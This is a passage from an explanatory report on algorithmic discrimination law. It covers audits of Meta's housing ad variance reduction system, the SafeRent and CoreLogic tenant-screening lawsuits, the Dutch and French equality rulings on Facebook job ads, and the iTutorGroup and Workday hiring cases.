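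Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and may reject an undeclared one, along with the advertiser's later ads. The researchers therefore ran pairs of ads for other things and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switches the VRS on. They used six ads: one for a hair product, which they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women, one for golf, which they expected it to show mostly to white men, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter list and contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Testing six ads for two characteristics, three times each, produced 36 pairs.

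The VRS reduced racial variance. In all 18 pairs used to test race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. There was less variance by sex to reduce, since 15 of the 18 pairs were already below 5% without the VRS.

The researchers did not know the eligible audience that Meta used as its baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS. This weakens the comparison because it is partly circular: ads will usually be close to their own average. However, about 43% of the voters Facebook could match to accounts were Black, almost the same as the estimated baseline of 42%, so the circularity probably had little effect.

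The other weakness is that the two ads in a pair went to different groups of voters, so that the ads wouldn't bid against each other. This means they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem, and chance differences in competition would be unlikely to explain why all 18 results went in the same direction.

Meta had also voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad under those labels, and it reached an audience that was 55% to 60% Black. That was close to the 60% to 65% it reached without the VRS, and well above the 43% to 44% it reached when declared as a housing ad. This suggests that the system worked best where Meta had a legal target to meet, though the evidence is only one ad, shown to three audiences under each label.

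### The cost of balance

The VRS made ads more expensive. Across the 36 pairs, it reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%.

In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it when the VRS was on. This happens when the VRS balances an audience by lowering bids for the favoured group. If it happened with an ad for flats, the gap between the groups would shrink, but nobody would be more likely to find a home. Six small tests of a hair-product ad cannot show how common this is in housing ads, and Guidehouse's data could not show it either, because they did not include costs or the number of different people reached.

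The settlement did not forbid this result, because it measured impressions rather than the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times. Half of the impressions go to each sex, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is evenly divided. The baseline has a similar flaw. It weights each eligible user by the number of ads they saw in the past 30 days, so heavy users count for more than people who rarely log in.

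Coverage also counts every ad equally, regardless of its size. Imana and colleagues showed why this matters using about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The final race target for larger ads allowed Meta to leave out 19% of them. If Meta left out the largest 19% of the political ads, the limit would not apply to 79% of the impressions. They had no evidence that Meta did this. Guidehouse's figures are slightly reassuring, since coverage on race was a little higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions (82.3%) than for all ads with at least 300 (81.3%). But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, and only a breakdown for the largest campaigns would show whether they were covered less often.

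The researchers also tried a simpler remedy. They divided the $20 budget into four equal parts and ran separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. These campaigns generally reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. But to do this for its advertisers, Meta would have to sort users openly by sex and estimated race and decide what to spend on each group, which invites a legal claim of disparate treatment. The VRS avoids giving the bidding system those labels, but it is harder for outsiders to understand.

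### After the agreement

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. It did not renew automatically, so the two sides would have had to ask the court for more time. Neither appears to have announced an extension, an early end or a decision about the future of the VRS. Without an extension, Meta's duties to run the system, meet the targets and keep the data it had given Guidehouse lapsed that day.

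Meta still had special rules for housing ads in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks company policy changes. The rules don't show whether the VRS is still running or how strict it is. The researchers' results for job and credit ads are a reason for doubt, because they suggest what Meta's system does when it has no agreed target to meet.

The public record had become thin well before the agreement ended. Meta had to produce a compliance report every four months, or about ten in total. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists only five reviews by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December.

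The government promised not to sue Meta again over the same practices while the agreement lasted. It can now sue over conduct after June 2022, but it has fewer people to bring a case. In *Remedies Abandoned*, a report for Human Rights Watch, Walk (2026) found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75% of its lawyers between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, and that HUD's fair housing office also shrank sharply. For now, paired ads are the most practical way for outsiders to check whether delivery has become skewed again, and anyone with an advertiser's account and a few hundred dollars can run them.

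## Tenant screening: the SafeRent and CoreLogic cases

Many landlords send applicants' details to a tenant-screening company, which searches credit, eviction or criminal records and returns a score or a recommendation. One such company, SafeRent Solutions, used to be called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, and renters have sued it under both names. In July 2023, two federal judges ruled on its products within a week of each other. In Connecticut, the company won after a trial because the judge found that landlords, not the company, turned people away. In Massachusetts, the judge let a similar claim go ahead.

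### How records become a recommendation

The Massachusetts case concerned the SafeRent Score, a number from 200 to 800. Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) summarizes the renters' allegations about how it works. SafeRent combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment records and evictions, weighting each by how well it predicts a successful tenancy. The landlord chooses a minimum score and can set a range for accepting people with conditions. SafeRent then returns "accept", "decline" or a conditional decision. Landlords cannot change the formula and do not know the weights.

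The Connecticut case concerned CrimSAFE, which filters criminal records. According to Bryant's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023), the landlord fills in a grid with 36 kinds of offence and four levels of seriousness, from felony convictions down to minor charges. For each combination, the landlord enters how many years back the search should go, up to 99 for convictions and seven for charges. If a landlord enters five years for minor theft charges, CrimSAFE flags an applicant charged four years ago but not one charged six years ago. The standard message for a flagged applicant is "Record(s) Found". Among the same applicants, CoreLogic's unfiltered product found criminal records for 14%, while CrimSAFE reported them for 6%.

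### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group refused her application because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and an employer, but Metropolitan said it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She rented a flat that cost $200 more a month. A different landlord rejected Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, but reversed its decision after she appealed.

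Louis, Douglas and a local agency that helps people find housing sued in May 2022. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history but left out the voucher. A housing authority pays its share of the rent directly to the landlord, so an old credit card debt should matter less for a voucher holder than for other tenants.

The plaintiffs had no figures on SafeRent Scores or refusals by race and relied instead on the credit scores of consumers in general. In October 2021, the median score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. About 45% of Black consumers had subprime scores, compared with 18% of white consumers. The defendants objected that these figures were not for Metropolitan's applicants or for the SafeRent Score, which had other inputs.

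In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view in someone else's lawsuit. It argued that the defendants had misstated what a disparate impact complaint must contain, and that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies. *Justice Department Files Statement of Interest in Fair Housing Act Case* also quotes HUD's general counsel, who said screening policies were not exempt "just because decisions are made by algorithm".

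Judge Angel Kelley largely agreed on 26 July 2023. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim. Kelley reasoned that if low credit scores make refusal more likely, and Black and Hispanic people more often have low scores, a policy that relies on credit scores will predictably refuse them more often. SafeRent could be liable because, as alleged, it alone decided how to calculate its scores. Kelley did dismiss the claims under chapter 93A, the consumer protection law that Massachusetts later used against Earnest, because the plaintiffs had not alleged egregious conduct.

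The parties settled in 2024, before anyone had to prove that the score caused the disparity. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, not to score applicants with vouchers unless an outside organization had validated the score. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) defines two groups. The first is everyone with a voucher who was denied housing in Massachusetts because of a SafeRent Score after 25 May 2021, and the second is the Black and Hispanic people in the first. Neither group includes Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers, although the complaint's credit figures applied equally to them.

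### The CrimSAFE trial

In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked her landlord, WinnResidential, to let her son Mikhail move in with her. Mikhail is Latino, and an accident the year before had left him unable to walk or talk. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the leasing agent turned him down. The agent could not see the record because WinnResidential had hidden these details from its on-site staff. The record was a shoplifting charge from before the accident, and he had not been convicted. Pennsylvania withdrew the charge in April 2017, and WinnResidential accepted him that June. The landlord's side later paid $50,000 to settle a complaint to Connecticut's human rights commission.

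Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic in 2018. In 2020, the court found national and state criminal justice statistics sufficient to send the disparate impact question to trial, according to *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein. At trial, the plaintiffs offered more local evidence. According to their *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (Dunn, Webber and Kirschner, 2023), this evidence showed racial and ethnic disparities in each of Connecticut's rental markets.

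The plaintiffs also proposed a less discriminatory alternative, in which CoreLogic would stop flagging people for charges without a conviction and for convictions more than nine years old, and would send the full record with every unfavourable report. The criminologist Lila Kazemian testified that people who avoid arrest for about five to nine years are then roughly as likely to offend as the general population.

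On 20 July 2023, Judge Vanessa Bryant ruled that CoreLogic had not made housing unavailable, so the size of the disparity did not matter and she did not evaluate any of this evidence. The landlord decided which records counted, who on its staff could see them, how to review them and whether to accept the applicant. CoreLogic trained landlords' staff to check that a record belonged to the applicant and then follow the landlord's own policy.

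Some evidence pointed the other way. In a 2015 proposal, CoreLogic had offered to relieve staff of interpreting criminal records and to deliver an "accept/decline leasing decision". WinnResidential had told the state commission that it did not know the facts behind the findings and trusted the results. Bryant gave more weight to CoreLogic's later materials and to the wording of the report, which used "decline" in the credit section but not in the criminal section.

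Her finding that landlords had the power to decide is well supported, but she gives no figures on how often they accepted applicants CrimSAFE had flagged. The software let staff record these acceptances, so the records could have shown whether landlords really reviewed flagged applicants or almost always refused them.

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*, but not all of the lower court's reasoning. It held that the Fair Housing Act exempts no type of company, so a screening company can be liable. But a plaintiff must show, as part of the prima facie case, that the company directly caused the refusal. A defendant is liable only for harm at "the first step" after its conduct. CoreLogic supplied the software, but WinnResidential then chose the settings and refused the application, so CoreLogic was not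 liable even if the refusal was foreseeable.

The court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center could not sue, because an advocacy group does not suffer a legal injury by spending money to oppose a company. That ended the claim about Black applicants, which only the Center had brought.

### Robust causality when a vendor scores and a landlord decides

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it limited those claims through a "robust causality requirement". The plaintiff must identify a policy of the defendant that causes the statistical gap between groups, not just show that the gap exists. This protects defendants from being held liable for disparities they did not create.

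A plaintiff who sues a tenant-screening vendor has to prove both that the score or filter causes the gap between groups and that the vendor's conduct causes the refusals.

An analyst with the formula and the applicants' records could test the link between the score and the racial gap in rejections. Suppose a score rejects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants. The analyst recalculates every score without credit history, and the rejections fall to 22 and 18. Credit history then accounts for 16 points of the 20-point gap. Kelley let the case proceed without requiring such a test. Almost all of the SafeRent score's inputs concerned money, and the complaint alleged racial disparities across them.

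SafeRent had not created the racial gap in credit scores, but Kelley also rejected the idea that this freed it from responsibility, because it had chosen to rely on the scores. This is the better reading of the requirement, since the employer in *Griggs* was responsible for requiring a diploma even though it had not created unequal schooling.

The link between the vendor and the refusals is where the two cases differ most.

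| | SafeRent Score, as alleged | CrimSAFE, as found at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what counted against an applicant | SafeRent | The landlord, using CoreLogic's categories |
| What the landlord chose | A minimum score | Offences, how far back to look and who saw the records |
| Could the landlord see the reasons? | It did not know how SafeRent calculated the score | Yes, unless it hid them from its own staff |
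| Result for the company | Claim survived, then settlement | Won at trial and on appeal |

The opacity of SafeRent's formula helped the renters in Massachusetts, because landlords' inability to read or change it made it plausible that SafeRent controlled the outcome. CrimSAFE's adjustable settings, by contrast, helped protect CoreLogic. A vendor could therefore reduce its legal risk by giving landlords more settings, even if the landlords kept rejecting the same people.

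The Second Circuit's decision does not bind courts in Massachusetts, but its approach would make a case like Louis's harder to win. SafeRent could argue that the landlord still chose the minimum score and sent the refusal. The renters' best answer would be that a landlord who cannot override the score exercises no judgement of its own. The court left some room for that argument, since it stressed that the trial had not shown WinnResidential to be "a mere conduit" for CoreLogic's policies. It also noted that several other appeals courts read the robust causality requirement more strictly than it had.

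Renters can avoid this problem by suing the landlord, as Louis also did, but the landlord may then have to justify a formula it has never seen. The same question about who is responsible arises when employers buy hiring software.

### Which renters to compare

The defendants' objection to the credit figures was serious, because the choice of comparison group can create or remove a disparity. In a hypothetical city, 100 of 1,000 white renters and 500 of 1,000 Black renters have vouchers. In both groups, 80% of renters without vouchers and 30% of those with vouchers would meet a landlord's minimum score. The landlord advertises that it requires good credit, so only one in five of those who would fail applies, while everyone who would pass does.

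| Comparison group | White renters who pass | Black renters who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All renters | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.73 |
| Actual applicants | 750 of 800 (94%) | 550 of 640 (86%) | 0.92 |
| Voucher holders | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 1.00 |

The ratio fails the four-fifths rule among all renters but passes easily among actual applicants, because most of the people whom the score would reject did not apply. This may have happened in the Massachusetts case, where the agency that sued alongside Louis alleged that it could not regularly encourage its clients to apply to landlords who used SafeRent. But figures for all renters are also flawed, because they include people who would never have wanted the flat or been able to afford it.

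Among voucher holders, the racial gap disappears. As in the earlier loan example, that doesn't rule out racial discrimination, because a larger share of the Black renters have vouchers. Massachusetts also prohibits discrimination against voucher users, so the difference between the 30% and 80% pass rates could support a separate claim.

The choice of comparison group mattered for the racial claim in Louis's case because everyone in the proposed group of Black and Hispanic renters had a voucher. Comparing them with white voucher holders would have shown whether race mattered among people with the same subsidy. Comparing them with all white applicants would also have captured the effect of ignoring vouchers. Credit scores for consumers in general could not show either result, so they were enough to start a lawsuit but would have been weak evidence at a trial.

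Criminal-record screening may also flag only a small share of applicants. In 2018, CrimSAFE found disqualifying records for 762 WinnResidential applicants, or 2.2% of the total. Bryant does not break this figure down by race. With so few people flagged, a large disparity would show up mainly in the refusals and hardly at all in the approval rates.

### What stayed hidden

SafeRent did not disclose its weights or the specific sources of its data. Judge Kelley refused to penalize the renters for this "informational disadvantage", since they could not plead details that only the company knew. No court had to examine SafeRent's formula, because Kelley assumed the renters' description was correct and the case settled before trial. In the Connecticut case, the courts could use CrimSAFE's settings, training materials and witness testimony to decide who was responsible.

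To prove a disparity at trial, the Massachusetts renters would have needed each applicant's score, the landlord's decision and an estimate of the applicant's race, but not the scoring formula. They would have needed access to the model to find out which input caused the disparity, or to test whether a score that took account of vouchers would work just as well.

The Arroyos had a more basic problem because they could not see the record itself. CoreLogic told Carmen Arroyo that she needed a power of attorney from her son, Mikhail, who was too disabled to grant one. The company did not tell her until November 2016 that a court certificate with a visible seal would do. She learned about the shoplifting charge from WinnResidential that December. Bryant awarded Mikhail $4,000 under credit reporting law for the impossible demand, but the appeals court reversed the award because his mother had never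 sent a valid certificate.

### HUD's guidance on screening

HUD published guidance on criminal records on 4 April 2016, about three weeks before WinnResidential refused Mikhail Arroyo. As Bryant summarizes it, a landlord cannot justify refusing people for past arrests alone, since an arrest does not prove that someone broke the law. For convictions, a landlord should consider what the crime was, how serious it was and how long ago it happened, and assess each applicant individually. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the guidance within two weeks and told them they were responsible for choosing lawful criteria. Bryant similarly read the guidance as a warning about how landlords use criminal records, not a ban on supplying them.

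In 2024, HUD issued broader guidance on tenant screening that covered credit and eviction records and addressed screening companies as well as landlords. HUD's guidance doesn't bind courts. Renters can no longer count on HUD to act on it either, because the agency now prioritizes intentional discrimination and has proposed to repeal its disparate impact rules. Five weeks after that proposal, the Second Circuit still used HUD's three-step test to decide the Arroyos' case.

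## Facebook job ads: Dutch and French equality bodies rule on test ads

In 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies each decided that Facebook discriminated by sex when it chose which users saw job ads. Both decisions relied on test ads that campaigners had bought and on a European rule that requires a company to disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it. They did not depend on inspecting Facebook's algorithm.

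### The test ads

Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, ran a small test there in 2021. It advertised real vacancies on Facebook without choosing an audience by sex, and 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics were men. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in".

In 2022 and 2023 Global Witness ran more ads in Britain, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. The Dutch test ran nine ads between 22 March and 23 April 2023, each linked to a real vacancy on the job site Indeed, according to the Curaçao Chronicle (2023). Facebook makes every advertiser pick an objective, and Global Witness chose clicks, so Facebook looked for users likely to follow the link. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023) lists only one other instruction to Facebook, that viewers be adults who lived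 in the country or had recently been there.

The table shows what percentage of the people who saw each ad were women. The Dutch figures come from Global Witness, as reported by the British news site Ekklesia and in *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm. The French figure for early childhood work comes from the French equality body.

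| Job advertised | Netherlands, 2023 | France, 2023 | United Kingdom, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 4% | about 10% | 4% |
| Chef | 21% | | |
| Pilot | | about 25% | 25% |
| Psychologist | | 88% | 77% |
| Early childhood work | | 94% | 95% |
| Receptionist | 97% | | |

The French body says women made up 15% of the people who saw an ad for a pilot job, while Global Witness had reported about a quarter. The two figures may come from different ads, but in both cases most of the people who saw the ad were men.

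### What the test controls for

Global Witness ran ads for different jobs with the same audience settings. Women made up 4% of the people who saw one Dutch ad and 97% of those who saw another. As with the paired ads in the housing research, neither the advertiser's targeting nor the mix of people on Facebook can explain the difference.

Competition from other advertisers is a more plausible explanation. If cosmetics companies pay heavily to reach women, a cheap job ad will be shown mostly to men. But the same competition should have pushed the receptionist ad towards men too. It could still explain part of the gap if the ads ran on different days, since ad prices change.

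The test does not show whether Facebook's system used sex as an input or inferred something similar from other data. It also covers only ads set up to get clicks, and an advertiser who asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible might have got a more even audience. Global Witness chose jobs with strong gender stereotypes, so the nine ads cannot show how unequal delivery is for Dutch job ads in general.

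The right baseline is also uncertain. A complaint by an American group of women truck drivers, summarized in Gupta Wessler's *Real Women in Trucking*, compares the people who saw an ad for truck drivers with all users interested in job hunting. Women were 54% of the job hunters but only 6% of those who saw the ad. Job hunters are a better baseline than the whole population, though they are not necessarily looking for work as truck drivers.

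### When the burden of proof moves

A 2006 European Union directive on equality between women and men at work prohibits indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. A company can defend a neutral practice that disadvantages one sex if the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Under article 19, once a complainant establishes facts from which a court or other authority may presume discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate.

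This differs from an American disparate impact case in two ways. An American complainant has to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, while a European one needs only facts that support a presumption of discrimination. And when an American company shows a business need, the complainant has to offer a less discriminatory alternative. A European company must itself show that its method is necessary, including why a less unequal method would not work.

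The rule began with the pay system at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, which paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. A union compared the pay of 157 employees and found that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. Employees knew their total pay but not how much each criterion had contributed, so a woman who earned less than a male colleague could not tell why.

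In its *Danfoss* judgment of 1989, the European Court of Justice held that an employer with a pay system "totally lacking in transparency" must prove that it does not discriminate if a female employee shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men. The Court did not require equal averages, and Danfoss could reward training, for example, if it showed that the training mattered for the work. But if an employer rewarded flexibility, meaning the quality of someone's work, and women consistently scored lower, the Court thought the employer must be misusing the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

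Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, twice applied for the same kind of software job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin and asked for the file of the person hired, but the company refused to give her any information. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that European law gave her no right to the file. But a national court could count the company's refusal to give any information, along with her undisputed qualifications and the lack of interviews, among the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination.

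Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled against Meister in 2013, as the employer's silence was not enough for her to win. Under *Danfoss* and *Meister*, opacity helps a complainant who already has other evidence. *Danfoss* required a measured gap between groups, and *Meister* treated an employer's refusal to disclose information as one circumstance among several.

### The Dutch ruling

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in June 2023. The Institute gives non-binding opinions on whether someone has broken equality law. It issued opinion 2025-17 on 18 February 2025.

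The Institute first had to decide whether the law applied to Meta, since Meta was not hiring anyone. It classified showing job ads as a service, and Dutch law prohibits service providers from discriminating by sex. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the Institute then held that Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it.

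Meta acknowledged that data on users' sex could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The algorithm learns from clicks, so if more men than women have clicked on ads for mechanics, it will show the next such ad to more men and collect still more clicks from them.

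Meta's public defence was mostly about how employers target job ads, rather than how its own system delivers them. Meta said that it restricted employers' targeting options, did not let them target by sex, and worked with outside experts on fairness. These restrictions can stop an employer from excluding women, but Global Witness had not excluded anyone. Meta also did not explain how it trains the system that delivers ads, as Dotto (2025) notes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

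The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping, investigate how far it occurred and take measures to neutralize it. Meta had not shown that it did so. Massachusetts made a similar complaint when it alleged that Earnest never tested its lending models. The Institute, however, could infer a failure to test because Meta had the burden of proof and produced too little evidence of testing.

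The presumption was well founded because a difference between 4% and 97% is far too large to be explained by who happened to be online, and Meta admitted that sex could play a part. The evidence did not show how many women had missed a job they wanted, but a presumption does not require that.

### The French ruling

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness and two French organisations, the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had filed the complaint.

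According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d’activité 2025* (2026), a test ad for an early childhood job went 94% to women and one for a pilot job went 85% to men. The authority concluded that these results, together with studies showing that algorithms can automate discrimination, supported a presumption of indirect discrimination. Each sex was less likely to see ads for jobs done mostly by the other. The authority thought this could harm women more, because jobs done mostly by men may pay better.

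HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the authority's finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". That wording would fit direct discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate treatment, but both bodies called the discrimination indirect. This was safer because a test of outputs can show that women saw fewer ads for mechanic jobs, but not whether the system withheld an ad from a particular woman because she was a woman or because of the pages she had visited.

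The authority recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France ensure job ads did not discriminate, and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta rejected the decision on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). NDTV published a longer version of the story, in which a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." The complainants welcomed the decision as apparently the first of its kind by a European regulator, although one of them, Global Witness, had helped to win the Dutch opinion eight months earlier.

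The French decision is not legally binding either, and the Défenseur des droits cannot fine anyone. If a company ignores a recommendation, the authority can order it to act by a certain date. If the company still refuses, the authority can publish a special report that names the company. It can also submit its analysis to a court when someone sues.

Meta does not appear to have announced a change to how it delivers job ads in either country, or a court challenge to either ruling. The French authority's annual report, published in April 2026, describes the recommendation without mentioning a reply from Meta. In October 2026, Bureau Clara Wichmann's lawyer Berty Bannor was still presenting the Dutch opinion as official confirmation of discrimination, in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

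### Do the ads only follow users' interests?

Facebook claims that it shows people what interests them, and this claim deserves a proper answer. More men than women work as mechanics, and more men may want to. An employer also wastes money on an ad that nobody clicks on.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women in a town use Facebook, and 300 of the men and 100 of the women would click on a job ad for a mechanic. If Facebook could identify these 400 people and showed the ad only to them, 25% of the audience would be women. For women to make up only 4% of the audience, as in the Dutch test, 24 men would have to be interested for every interested woman.

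Now suppose that Facebook can't tell who is interested and goes by sex alone. It can show the ad to 5,000 people, and it picks 4,800 men and 200 women. A man who would have clicked has a 48% chance of seeing the ad, while a woman who would have clicked has a 2% chance. She is as interested as he is, but she is less likely to see the ad because other women are less interested.

Facebook's real system has data on much more than its users' sex, so it falls somewhere between these two cases. The strength of the defence depends on how close the system is to the first. Meta could find out by showing the same ad to equal numbers of randomly chosen men and women and counting the clicks or, better, the applications. Its ordinary click records are less useful, because women who never saw an ad had no chance to click on it.

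Outside evidence suggests that Facebook partly relies on stereotypes. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an ad for truck drivers that reached 4,864 men and 386 women. The organisation then ran several versions in France, all linking to a page of truck driver jobs. One used only the feminine word for a driver, one showed a country road instead of a truck, and another showed cosmetics. The mix of men and women who saw the ad changed with the picture.

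This is suggestive, but a picture of cosmetics might really attract more clicks from women. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had ruled out that explanation in their 2019 experiments with paired ads. They made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space while software could still read the image. Delivery was skewed in much the same way. Since users couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software must have been predicting their reactions from the content of the image.

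Another possible defence is that men and women differ in their qualifications. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) reports on an audit that tested this by pairing jobs with the same requirements. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers were mostly men and Instacart's mostly women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to relatively more men and the Instacart ad to relatively more women. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without it.

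Showing people relevant ads is a legitimate aim, but even if groups really differed in their interests, Meta would still have to prove that this much inequality was necessary to achieve that aim. The system it built for American housing ads makes that difficult, since it reduced racial skew while raising the cost per thousand people reached by about 12% on average. Meta could argue that the increase would be larger for job ads, and only Meta has the data to show that.

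### Could a fair but opaque system lose?

A platform whose job ads reach mostly men for reasons any court would accept could still lose a discrimination case if it kept no records and ran no tests. Once a campaign group measures the skew, the burden of proof moves to the platform, which has only assurances to offer.

If the platform's ads reached men and women equally, there would be no disparity to explain, and it could keep its algorithm secret. The rule affects opaque systems with unequal results, including some fair ones, whose owners will sometimes lose their cases.

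That is mostly the purpose of the rule. In *Danfoss*, the employees could not find out how the company set their pay, but the company easily could. Job seekers on Facebook are worse off, because people rarely know about an ad they did not see. If job seekers had to prove how the algorithm worked, a company could protect itself from almost any claim by keeping the algorithm secret.

The rule shifting the burden of proof also makes up for weak powers of investigation, because it gives companies a reason to answer questions. The Défenseur des droits can demand information from private companies, but its powers are limited. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés* (Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz, 2026) explains that the authority may refer the matter to prosecutors if someone ignores a summons, but if they attend and refuse to answer a question, it treats this as the right to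 remain silent.

When the authority gets access to a system, it can identify the part that causes harm, which Global Witness's test ads could not do. For another decision in 2025, it brought in researchers to analyse the algorithms of a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. They found that workers could lose points, and therefore income, because of opaque ratings.

The rule would be unfair if a company had no way to rebut the presumption. A company with a secret algorithm has a way, because it can show the algorithm to the authority in confidence. A model that its own engineers cannot interpret is a harder case, but they can still experiment with it without explaining its individual decisions. They can remove users' sex and its closest proxies from the inputs, deliver the same ads again and see how much of the skew remains.

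A better objection is that a few test ads may create a presumption of discrimination too easily. A campaigner could buy a hundred ads, publish the five most lopsided results and leave a fair platform to explain them. An equality body should therefore ask to see every result and have the test repeated. Global Witness offered its full results on request, and similar skews appeared in Britain two years earlier, so the objection has little force against these rulings. It would have more force against a ruling on a small job site without Meta's data or engineers.

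## Hiring software: the iTutorGroup and Workday cases

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In early 2020 Wendy Pincus applied with her real birth date, and the company's software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent in the same details with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, as HR Dive recounts from the EEOC's complaint.

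The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants (EEOC, 2023). The company settled in August 2023 for $365,000, or roughly $1,800 per applicant. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) records that the company denied all the allegations and argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) does not protect. The decree forbids the company to ask for birth dates before making an offer, although it had already stopped hiring American tutors.

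The law firm Seyfarth points out that the iTutorGroup complaint described only a form that asked for a birth date and software that applied an age cut-off. Many news reports nonetheless called the lawsuit the first AI hiring case.

### Why one changed birth date was enough

Pincus had run a paired test in which she changed only her age. Age is the protected characteristic itself, so there was no proxy variable to argue about. The speed of the first rejection suggests that no person read her application.

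One pair of applications that differ only in birth date is convincing only because iTutorGroup's software followed a fixed rule. A fixed rule gives identical applications the same result, so the changed birth date must have caused the different result. If iTutorGroup had instead picked 20% of applicants for interviews at random, the chance of a rejection followed by an invitation would have been 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, even without discrimination.

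The test did not reveal the cut-off age or that it differed for men and women. An outsider could have found both with a few more applications, since five are enough to locate a cut-off among 32 possible ages if each one halves the remaining range. Only the company's records could show how many people it had rejected.

An age cut-off is disparate treatment, so the EEOC did not need to measure a gap between groups or propose a less discriminatory alternative. The company could have defended the rule only by showing that the job required younger people, which would be hard to argue for English tutors.

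The same test is much less effective on a model that scores résumés. The model may never receive a birth date but could infer age from a graduation year or a long career. Changing those details also changes the applicant's experience. The effect may also be small. If a model advances 20% of younger applicants and 17% of older ones, a tester would need about 2,600 independent applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

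### Mobley's rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to advertise jobs, collect applications and sort applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging race, age and disability discrimination.

Mobley argued that the software could infer his race from his degree from a historically Black college, his age from his graduation year and his disability from personality tests, according to Fisher Phillips. He also alleged that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with the employer's requirements and are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. Like Goldman Sachs's defence of the Apple Card, this does not rule out the use of proxies for those characteristics.

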